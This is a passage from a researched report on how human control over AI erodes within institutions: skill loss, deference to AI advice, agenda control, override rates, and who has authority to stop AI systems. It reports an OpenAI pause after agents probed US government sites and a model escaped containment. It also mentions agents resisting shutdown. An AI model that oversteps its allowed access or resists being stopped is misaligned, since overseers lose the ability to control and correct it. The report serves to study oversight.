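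It is much less certain whether any of this accumulates over years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in their practice were associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those linked to elite competition teams. This is a correlation, and people may have turned to AI because they were improving slowly. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI adoption mostly show how people use skills they already have, so a shortage of new experts could develop without appearing in the data.

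### The missing junior loop

Catalini and colleagues call the economic version of this problem the "missing junior loop". In their model, people build expertise by doing routine work, and the experts who check AI output today began with the junior tasks that AI now does. A firm that automates those tasks saves money immediately but later has fewer people who can check AI output.

At the benefits agency, a trainee costs $160 a day and decides 16 claims, which the AI would decide for $16. Training one person therefore costs an extra $144 a day, or $36,000 a year, and the agency gets no benefit from it this year. If the agency trains nobody and 10% of its 50 reviewers leave each year, about 17 of them will remain after ten years. Their replacements will have reviewed thousands of claims but never decided one. Private firms have another reason not to train people, because a rival can hire them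 away once they are useful.

Catalini and colleagues also describe a "codifier's curse", in which experts make themselves less necessary. When the agency's reviewers write down why a decision was wrong, the vendor can use their explanations to train the next version of the system, though claimants may well benefit from this.

The model assumes that people become experts by doing routine work. It does not measure how many junior jobs AI has removed or how much expertise has been lost as a result. Catalini and colleagues also expect practice in AI-run simulations to help people master skills faster. If it does, a firm could lose its junior jobs and still produce experts, as long as somebody pays for the simulations.

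### People who stop forming a view

A reviewer with automation bias accepts an answer already on the screen. People can also ask an AI system what to think or do when they have no view of their own. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used an automated tool to rate how likely each conversation was to distort the user's picture of reality, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values.

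The most common kind of severe case, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. An AI that confirms false beliefs falls outside non-adversarial loss of control, as does the chatbot that praises bad business plans. The other two kinds are more relevant. Some users asked for word-for-word romantic messages through 50 or 100 exchanges, apparently sent them with few or no changes, and came back for the next one. A few later regretted messages they had let Claude write, saying things like "it wasn't me".

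In feedback that users sent to Anthropic, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got more positive ratings than average. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who send feedback had changed. Training on such ratings, like training on tired users' approvals, could reward answers that leave the user with nothing to decide.

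The study counts risky conversations and is not an experiment or a before-and-after comparison. It usually cannot show what users did next or whether they would have formed their own view without Claude. Most of the risk was in personal matters such as relationships and health, so the study is only indirect evidence about people who oversee AI at work. A benefits reviewer who asked the system whether its own refusal was fair, and copied the answer into the file, would be doing something similar, but nobody has counted how often that happens.

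### How well the premises hold

People can judge a lot of work that they couldn't produce. A diner can tell that soup is too salty, and a new reviewer can see that the AI recorded the rent as $900 when it is $600 in the agreement. It is harder to notice that a clause on page four changes the type of tenancy, and a reviewer who has never decided a claim may not know to look for it. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin, AI use did the least damage to people's ability to read code and the most to their ability to find out why it failed, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison. Oversight depends heavily on the ability to find out why something failed when an error looks like ordinary work.

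More practice does not always mean more skill. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in a larger share of colonoscopies than their senior colleagues did in all three phases, perhaps because they looked more carefully or overestimated the size of what they saw. The study of pilots suggests that recent practice matters more than a long career. Experts might therefore need only a modest amount of regular practice to stay competent, which would make the skill easier to preserve than the argument implies.

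AI can also teach, so automation need not reduce learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better in mathematics practice than a group without AI, but worse once they had to work alone. A version designed as a tutor largely removed the harm. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites another randomised trial, in which AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class. But employers, unlike schools, usually choose AI for the work it gets done rather than for what its users learn. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers who let the AI write everything finished fastest but learned much less than those who asked about concepts.

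None of the experiments lasted long enough to establish or rule out a permanent loss of skill. The randomised trials show that some kinds of AI assistance reduce how much people learn in a single session. The colonoscopy studies cover months or years, but they didn't assign AI use at random, so they can't separate its effect from other changes over time.

Results can also improve while human skill weakens. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) observes that people working with AI are often more capable than before, even if they might be less capable without it. Suppose the agency's system improves from 100 errors a day to 20, while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 30%. Far fewer claimants suffer on an ordinary day. But if an update introduces a new misreading, the reviewers will take about twice as long to notice it, and they will be worse at deciding claims by hand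 if the director has to switch the system off.

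## How decisions pass from people to AI inside institutions

An organisation can reach the benefits agency's position, with 50 reviewers and 20,000 automated decisions a day, without anyone having chosen it. Suppose the agency's AI system at first only drafted decisions, which caseworkers could sign or change. Reading a draft is quicker than writing a decision, so managers raised the daily target from 20 claims per caseworker to 60, or one every eight minutes. About 330 people could now do the work of 1,000. To keep decisions consistent, the agency then required anyone who changed a draft to write down the reason and get a supervisor's signature. This took 24 minutes, enough time to handle three other claims, so caseworkers began to change only drafts that were plainly wrong. Because so few drafts were changed, the legislature let the system issue straightforward decisions alone, and within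 a few years almost every claim was classed as straightforward.

Every step was lawful, and someone had a decent reason for each. But it is hard to say who refused a particular claim, because no reviewer saw it. The director approved a procedure, the minister approved a law, and the vendor built what the contract specified. Large bureaucracies also divide responsibility among many people without AI, but before the agency used AI, at least one person had read the claim and could have declined to sign the refusal. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that many reasonable delegations can add up to "a situation in which no human is really deciding anything".

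The agency's targets contributed to this as much as its software did. A caseworker who overrode the system completed three fewer claims each time, and this counted against them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not harm the careers of staff whose managers measure their throughput.

### Counting who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes a way to measure this kind of shift. It uses social choice theory, the study of collective decision processes, such as how a group turns its members' votes into one outcome (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*).

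The model describes a group by its decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members' agreement settles a choice whatever everyone else prefers, and minimal if it would stop being decisive when any member left. In a five-member committee that decides by majority, four members who agree are decisive but not minimal, because one of them could leave and the other three would still win. Any three members form a minimal coalition. The number of ways to choose three people from five is

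5! / (3! × 2!) = 10,

so the committee has ten minimal coalitions.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also name three ways AI can reduce human agency. Human disenfranchisement removes people from decisions, AI enfranchisement gives AI systems a place in the group that decides, and agenda control lets AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

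If AI systems take two of the committee's five seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, so the change is visible only in who belongs to them. Only one is still all human, six contain two humans and one AI system, and three contain one human and both AI systems.

If two people leave the committee and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three form a majority. Two people can then settle a matter that used to need three, although the composition looks perfect because all three minimal coalitions are entirely human.

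The count can understate the AI systems' influence. Two AI members can't outvote three humans, but they may well vote alike, especially if they run on the same model. If they do, they win unless all three humans vote against them. The metrics give the same result whether the two AI systems always agree or never do.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how close a group is to this state, because each change toward it may look harmless.

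### An AI system that writes the shortlist

Suppose all five committee members are human again, but an AI system first cuts 20 options to three. The membership, voting rule and coalitions are the same as before.

| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | All-human coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three humans and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Three humans | 3 | 2 | 3 |
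| Five humans with an AI-written shortlist | 10 | 3 | 10 |

An AI system that chooses the shortlist can make almost any option win, even if the vote is free and honest. Suppose the system picks three of 20 options for a committee to vote on, and a majority of the committee would rank the 20 in a clear order from best to worst. If the system shortlists the bottom three, the 18th-best option wins. It can do the same for any option except the two least popular, by shortlisting it with two that rank lower.

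*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies an agenda setter who has no vote but chooses each proposal after seeing how the last vote went. Suppose towns A, B and C share $90 million equally, and the setter keeps whatever they give up. The setter first proposes $31 million each for A and B and nothing for C. The second proposal gives A $32 million, B nothing and C $1 million. The third gives A nothing, B $1 million and C $2 million. Each proposal passes because two of the three towns gain $1 million each, and after three votes the setter has $87 million.

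The voters in these towns look only one vote ahead, but Ali and colleagues show that an agenda setter can have "dictatorial power" even over voters who anticipate later proposals. Roughly, this requires that for every outcome except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. The model also assumes that the setter knows everyone's preferences, which is a strong assumption for office software.

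In a non-adversarial loss of control, an AI system can exclude the option a committee would have chosen without favouring any outcome itself, by applying an honest criterion. Suppose it ranks 20 options by cost and shows a five-member committee only the three cheapest. The committee never considers a more expensive option that all five members would have preferred. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* raises a similar concern about military software that recommends actions to commanders, arguing that such systems structure the decision before a human becomes involved.

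The coalition model can represent a shortlist if the analyst treats shortlisting as a separate decision. The AI system alone chooses which 17 options to drop, so it is the only minimal coalition for that decision. But the decision is easy to miss. Boudreaux calls agenda control practically invisible, because people don't learn about the options that an AI system leaves out. A committee that can see the full list and ask for a different selection keeps much more control than one that sees only the shortlist, but both have the same ten coalitions.

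### Where the model fits badly

The definition of the end state also fits a human dictatorship. If one person decides everything, that person is the only minimal coalition, just as an AI system would be if it decided everything. The definition also fits a jury of twelve that must be unanimous, because the only minimal coalition is all twelve jurors. Such a jury has not lost its agency, so the number of minimal coalitions means little without their size and membership.

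It is also unclear how much the mathematics shows about whether a loss can be reversed. A legislature can pass a law that restores a committee's old membership, but the list of coalitions doesn't show how hard that would be. Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state might be permanent: the AI systems might not hand power back, people might have lost the skills to take it, and removing the systems might be very costly. Only the last two apply to systems that obey, and an organisation would have to establish them separately, by testing its staff's skills or estimating the cost of removing the systems.

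The model suits courts with several judges, company boards and legislatures, because they have members and voting rules. It suits hierarchies less well. On paper, the benefits agency's director could decide any matter alone, so the agency was in the end state before it bought any software. In practice, the director depended on caseworkers, who could object, work slowly or point out that an instruction was illegal. To describe the agency properly, a researcher would have to find out who could really settle each type of decision, which is much harder than reading an organisation chart.

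A list of formal members also leaves out an adviser whom everyone follows. A committee has the same coalitions whether it accepts every recommendation from an AI adviser or ignores them all. A researcher could count the adviser as a member, but would first need evidence that its advice changes what people decide. Niu (2026) uses the history of imperial China to describe "chancellorization", in which a ruler keeps formal authority while the capacity to govern moves to the administrators who prepare decisions. Niu also argues that AI advice can make failures less visible to the public even if it doesn't make them less likely.

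No published study appears to have applied the model to a real organisation. In June 2026 RAND was still developing the "agency audits" meant to do so. For now, the model is mainly useful for showing that membership, numbers and agenda can change separately.

### How often officials overrule a recommendation

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations. This rate is easy to collect, but it is informative only alongside a record of what people decide without advice. Suppose caseworkers receive 1,000 recommendations and override 20. If, working alone, they would have reached a different answer in 100 of the 1,000 cases, they deferred to the system in 80 of them. If they would have differed in only 20, they never deferred. The override rate is 2% either way.

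The best evidence of this kind comes from American courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on tools that estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. In the first randomised field trial, of 1,891 cases, judges followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but their predictions about reoffending were wrong about as often as those of judges without the tool. Several other studies found that judges frequently overrode such tools.

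The review found no sign that judges relied too much on the tools. In Virginia, the effect of the recommendations shrank over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a similar pattern in Kentucky, where judges adjusted to a tool and then gradually returned to their old habits. This is good evidence that officials don't inevitably hand over their decisions once they receive advice from a computer.

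How judges use scoring tools is weaker evidence about current AI. Most of these tools are simple formulas, and one widely used version adds up points for nine factors. They are also only modestly accurate, scoring between 0.64 and 0.73 in one set of studies, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A judge who sees such a tool make obvious mistakes has good reason to ignore it, and might defer more to a system that is nearly always right. Judges also have far more status and independence than a caseworker with a target of 60 claims a day.

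A high override rate isn't always good either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant details that it lacked. Others did worse, partly because they tended to jail people with an address in another state, which is weak evidence of risk. In another study's simulations, following a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. An agency that rewarded its staff for overriding the system would probably get many bad overrides.

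Child protection workers have been even harder to sway. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed recorded meetings in a Colorado county about 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. For a randomly chosen subset, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would later be removed from home. The score changed the decision in only two cases, and the researchers found no significant link between scores and decisions. When a score contradicted the team's view, the caseworkers usually explained why they thought the tool was wrong. They dismissed one score of 19 because the concerns behind it were old and colleagues had already investigated them.

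The procedure probably helped the teams hold their own view. They spent about 12 minutes on each report and were told to look at the score only after discussing the evidence. Boudreaux similarly writes down his own ideas before asking an AI model for its ideas. By contrast, Claude Code users approve nearly all permission requests, which appear while they are trying to get something else done. The jobs are very different, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of time or of forming a view first. The Colorado tool was also new, the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, and the study covers only one county.

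People can keep control of a decision without ignoring the tool that advises them. In another child protection experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), workers could consult an algorithm but remained free to disagree with it, and children's wellbeing improved. The experiment ran for several years, but it would take longer studies to show whether workers' independence lasts.

There are few comparable figures on how often officials disagree with newer AI systems in government, although governments are adopting such systems quickly. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports that 41 American agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than in 2024. At the Social Security Administration, 17 uses help serve the public and process benefits. These inventories don't record such disagreements.

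### What software did, and what people chose

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known case of a government automating benefit decisions with disastrous results. From 2016, the welfare agency used software that spread people's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared it with the income they had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, had an annual income of A$26,000. The software treated this as A$1,000 every fortnight, so the person appeared to have hidden income while on benefits. People could receive a demand for repayment unless they proved otherwise, which sometimes required payslips from years earlier.

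Staff had previously checked such discrepancies by hand, about 20,000 a year. The automated scheme sometimes sent that many notices in a week. In Moon and Boudreaux's terms this was human disenfranchisement, but it involved no AI in the modern sense, and the software calculated as designed. Officials chose to treat an average as evidence of a debt and to make the claimant disprove it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law, according to a royal commission's 2023 report. Ministers could have ended the scheme at any time, but it ran until late 2019. The government later agreed to refund about A$720 million on 470,000 debts.

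Robodebt is therefore poor evidence that people lose control to software, and better supports the claim that automation lets a bad policy reach far more people before anyone stops it. The agency no longer needed staff to examine each debt, and some of them would surely have noticed that a claimant's payslips contradicted the averaged income.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used an automated system that selected claims for closer checks based partly on nationality. Staff who examined a selected claim did not learn why the system had picked it. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* reports that more than 20,000 families were falsely accused of fraud and that the scandal helped bring down the government in 2021.

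But officials and judges, not the software, were responsible for the harshest part of the policy, the penalty. The tax authority read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they could not document their own share of the childcare costs, even when the missing amount was small. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. Better oversight of the algorithm could have spared some families from suspicion, particularly those it singled out by nationality, but even a perfect explanation of the risk score would not have changed what a parent owed.

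Albania's government announced a transfer of power to AI very publicly. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would make public contracts free of corruption. According to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026), Diella began as a chatbot that a state agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. A year after Rama's announcement, prosecutors were investigating that agency over alleged bid-rigging, *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (ABC Color, 2026) reported. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026), a hostile account, calls Diella a smokescreen for corruption.

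Diella's duties seem to have been narrower than its ministerial title suggests. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that it presented a reform of centralised purchasing in a video message. But an undated government announcement, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, describes AI in public procurement as a goal for the autumn of the following year. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama has also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella in the new purchasing system.

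A count of AI systems with formal posts would include Albania's Diella as a cabinet member, although there is little sign that it has decided who wins a contract. The count would miss the benefits agency's system, which has no title but decides 20,000 claims a day. If Diella does begin to assess bids, its influence will depend on whether officials can see the bids it rejects and have time to read them.

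## Who has the authority to stop an AI system

Even if Albanian officials found that Diella was rejecting good bids, somebody would still have to stop it. At the benefits agency, the reviewer who notices the tenancy error can report it but has no authority to halt the system. The director has that authority but may not hear about the error for weeks. The vendor's engineers could halt the system within a minute, but they have neither seen the error nor received an order, so the system keeps running.

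*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical from institutional control. People have technical control of an AI system if they can monitor, constrain or stop it. Institutional control requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide when to use those abilities. It depends on technical control, because nobody can carry out an order to stop a system that can't be stopped, but technical control doesn't provide any of those four things.

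The independence of the people involved in stopping an AI system is easy to overlook. If the reviewer's manager is responsible for the number of claims closed each day, the manager has a reason to wait for more evidence before troubling the director. Rosenbacke and colleagues also regard a stopping power that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". The director's power is only a claim by this standard, because nobody at the agency has tried working without the AI for even a day. However, they don't want organisations to compete on how often they use their stopping powers, and they consider the number of decisions that changed after someone objected to be better evidence of control.

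### From escalators to AI agents

Perez, a law professor, divides the problem of stopping a machine into four questions. The first is technical and covers what people can stop, how fast and with what side effects. The others are who has the authority to stop the machine, what evidence is enough to trigger a stop, and whose knowledge counts when people disagree. The answers differ greatly between an escalator, a chemical plant, a railway and an AI agent.

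| | What people can stop | Who may stop it | Evidence needed | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once | Anyone present | A visible danger | Anyone's |
| Process plant | The process, in a set order | Trained operators; regulators and courts by order | Limits fixed in advance | Experts' and officials' |
| Railway | One train, with effects on others | Passengers raise an alarm; drivers and controllers act on it | Rules for each role | Passengers' and staff's |
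| AI agent | One part of the system at a time | Developer, user and infrastructure firm, each for its own part | Mostly the company's own judgement | Divided among developer, deployer and user |

People can fail to stop even an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. People walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding passengers to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

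On a railway, the person who sees the danger usually can't stop the train directly. If a passenger pulls the alarm between stations on a modern British train, the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. This arrangement is sensible, but passengers may not know about it. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

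An AI agent has several off switches, and different companies control them. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene: the model, its connections to other software, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Stopping the model prevents new instructions but doesn't cancel those it has already sent. If the benefits agency's vendor switched off the model at noon, the payments system could keep paying incorrect awards from that morning all afternoon.

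Even an obedient agent is hard to stop if three companies each control part of it and none has the authority to halt the whole. Perez worries that agents may also resist being stopped, which would be active loss of control.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez studied what happens in practice using the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop classification rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. Perez dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

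In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Later apologies, software patches and lawsuits did not count as stops, nor did withdrawing the system after the harm was complete. In the remaining 241 cases, companies withdrew their own systems 76 times, agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. A technical cut-off inside the system, which is probably what most people imagine when they hear "kill switch", accounted for only 32 stops.

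The models also judged whether a stop had been possible, choosing among four answers:

- Someone used an available stop.
- A stop was available but nobody used it.
- A stop was possible, but the necessary technology or authority was missing.
- No stop was possible even in principle.

In 340 of the 972 cases where the system was not stopped, a stop was available but nobody used it. In 126, the technology for a stop was missing. In the remaining 506, the technology existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it or to make its owner use it. American courts, for example, used a program called COMPAS for years to predict reoffending, despite well-documented criticism of its accuracy and racial bias. The courts that heard challenges did not halt it, and no other institution had a procedure for suspending it.

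What was missing depended heavily on the kind of harm:

| Harm | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

The physical cases include self-driving cars and robots that could not detect a danger in time. They also include 18 cases with chatbots and similar systems, mostly about self-harm or bad medical advice. For AI agents of all kinds, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Agents were still stopped more often than other systems, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for systems with no autonomy. Perez can't tell whether institutions are warier of agents or agents are more dangerous. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted a stop, so resistance explains almost none of the unstopped harm in the database.

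### How far to trust the count

Perez fixed the coding questions before the models began. Perez set the rules for settling disagreements after a preview of 200 incidents, but before applying them to the whole set. The models agreed on what had stopped a system in 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop had been possible in only 60%. Two coders will often agree by chance when most cases have the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for whether a stop was possible, which is fairly weak.

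Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed, and changed the codes for five. Some of the final codes are still debatable. For example, Robodebt is coded as stopped by a court because an Australian court set aside one of its debts in November 2019, but the government had already stopped raising debts that way by then.

The 80% figure for unstopped harm is robust, rising slightly to 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. The finding that the missing element was usually authority is much less secure. The coding rules always counted deepfakes and other AI-made content spread through online platforms as a legal gap, and both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 were technical gaps instead, because platforms have no reliable way to screen such content, the share with missing authority would fall from 80% to 41%. This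 assumption is extreme, but Perez accepts that the result depends heavily on how one classifies these harms.

Like the databases that Wang and colleagues used, this one misses errors that nobody notices and therefore nobody stops, so the true share of stopped systems may be lower than it shows. The share could instead be higher, because people are less likely to report a harm that someone quietly prevented.

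If a journalist had reported the tenancy error, the study would probably have classed it as a case where someone could have stopped the system but nobody did. That category would include both a director who never heard about the error and one who knew but couldn't afford a shutdown. In many of the 340 cases in this category, the obstacle may therefore have been cost or missing information rather than reluctance to act.

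### What the law requires

Perez also examined forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible: the European Union's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Most of these provisions concern a service, its users or its place on the market. Only the EU's act, one of the Korean acts and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system in operation.

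California's requirement is narrow. If a customer alters an AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, the developer must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours. Korea's is much broader. The head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has a good reason not to. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole government and no particular body is responsible for using it.

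Seven out of forty understates the legal authority to stop AI systems. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws that address much the same problem with companion chatbots, and others are voluntary documents. Perez also left out general laws, such as vehicle codes, that regulators already use to stop AI systems. In 2023, for example, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless taxis after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. But regulators can suspend a permit only where the law requires one, and most AI systems don't need one.

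Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known provision for stopping an AI system. It applies to high-risk systems, including those that decide claims for public benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that human overseers can halt them in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The article does not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or what counts as a safe state. For example, if a benefits agency's system stops halfway through a batch of claims, it is unclear whether holding every payment in the batch is safer than releasing those already approved.

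Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency would have to make that judgement about its own use of the system, relying on the vendor's instructions. No public authority can stop the system directly. A national regulator can require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it, but may allow up to 15 working days for this, during which the agency's system would decide another 300,000 claims.

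These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

The United States has no federal law designed for stopping AI systems, so the government had to use export controls for the June 2026 suspension. California requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027, but neither state's law lets the officials who receive a report halt the model. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill, S.B. 1047, that would have required developers of large models to be able to shut them down fully. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require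 large developers to maintain several ways of stopping their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use one after a serious incident. The bill had not passed when Perez wrote in October.

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Approval before release can prevent some harm, but it would not help with a fault like the tenancy error, which reviewers found only after the system had been deciding claims for weeks.

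### A stop that a company used

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The reasons involved active loss of control, but the pause is also evidence about authority. It was the company's second pause in three months, and Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to need more. By Rosenbacke and colleagues' standard, OpenAI's power to stop its own training is therefore real.

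The stop that came before the pause was slow. 吴's *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026) reports that an automatic alert went off within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but they ended the training job only after two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, so hesitation or unclear authority does not fully explain the delay.

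OpenAI now has a central system that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself goes down, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The procedure for deciding matters much more, because it can take far longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, under rules OpenAI announced in August, an alert must reach staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring tools detecting a problem. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the job immediately. These two steps can take up to an hour, in which case the 35 seconds make up about 1% of the total delay.

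The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. An engineer who is unsure after half an hour has to stop, and doesn't need to persuade a superior first. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the similar example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices reach a preset level so that nobody has to decide in a panic. During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the same principle to whole training runs, arguing that developers should have to document why a run is safe before continuing it.

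Nobody outside OpenAI controlled when the pause began or ended. The company said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed or paused some work, but that neither was stopping. Outside evaluators can warn a company but generally can't make it stop.

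The pause is also weak evidence about systems that people already depend on. OpenAI lost 11 days of research on its newest models, which is a serious setback in a race with other companies, but few customers could have relied on those models yet. At the benefits agency, an 11-day halt would leave about 200,000 people waiting for a decision.

### The danger of making it too easy

The power to stop AI systems can itself cause harm, as emergency stops on escalators and trains have. Pranksters press escalator stop buttons, and the sudden halt can injure people. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons for this reason, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a passenger. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

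AI systems also create a risk that someone will impersonate a person with the authority to stop them. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. If anyone who sounds official can stop the benefits agency's system, a criminal could threaten to stop it every week unless the agency paid.

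Governments can abuse such a power too. An official who could switch off any AI system in an emergency might be tempted to declare a false one to shut down systems at a company that had criticised the president, or at a news service shortly before an election.

These are good reasons to limit stopping powers, but it doesn't follow that such powers should be rare. How easy it should be to stop a system depends largely on what a mistaken stop would cost. Suppose the benefits agency has 100 caseworkers, as in the earlier example, and lets any senior reviewer halt the AI for one day. Each halt would delay 18,400 claims by a day and cost about $55,000. If a real fault causes 500 wrong decisions a day at $600 each, a justified halt would prevent $300,000 of harm. Even if four in five halts were false alarms, all five would cost $276,000, slightly less than the justified one saved.

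This result depends on the time limit. The ten-day halt in the earlier example cost about $3 million, or 55 times as much as a one-day halt. An agency could therefore let many people order a short stop and require much better evidence for a long one. Perez similarly proposes that emergency orders expire quickly unless the authority renews them. The AI Kill Switch Act relies more on appeals. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

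Time limits and appeals protect less well against a determined government. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban because the department had treated every rig as equally dangerous as the one that failed. The department then withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court ruled that this was not contempt, since the first court had blocked only the original ban. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

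## Whether economies and states would still serve people they do not need

A court or regulator may have the power to stop an AI system, but whether it uses that power for ordinary people depends on politics. Governments have many reasons to look after their people, and one is that they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. According to the gradual disempowerment thesis, AI could remove this reason, and people would then lose influence over economies, states and cultures step by step, even if no AI system disobeyed anyone.

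Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the best-known statement of the thesis in *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper. They point out that people influence society deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because companies and governments depend on their labour and thinking. AI could weaken both kinds of influence. The argument has roughly six premises, only some of which describe things anyone has observed.

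| Premise | Observed or forecast |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need their work, taxes, military service and attention | Observed, though how much depends on need is disputed |
| AI will replace people in nearly all these roles | Forecast; observed only for some tasks |
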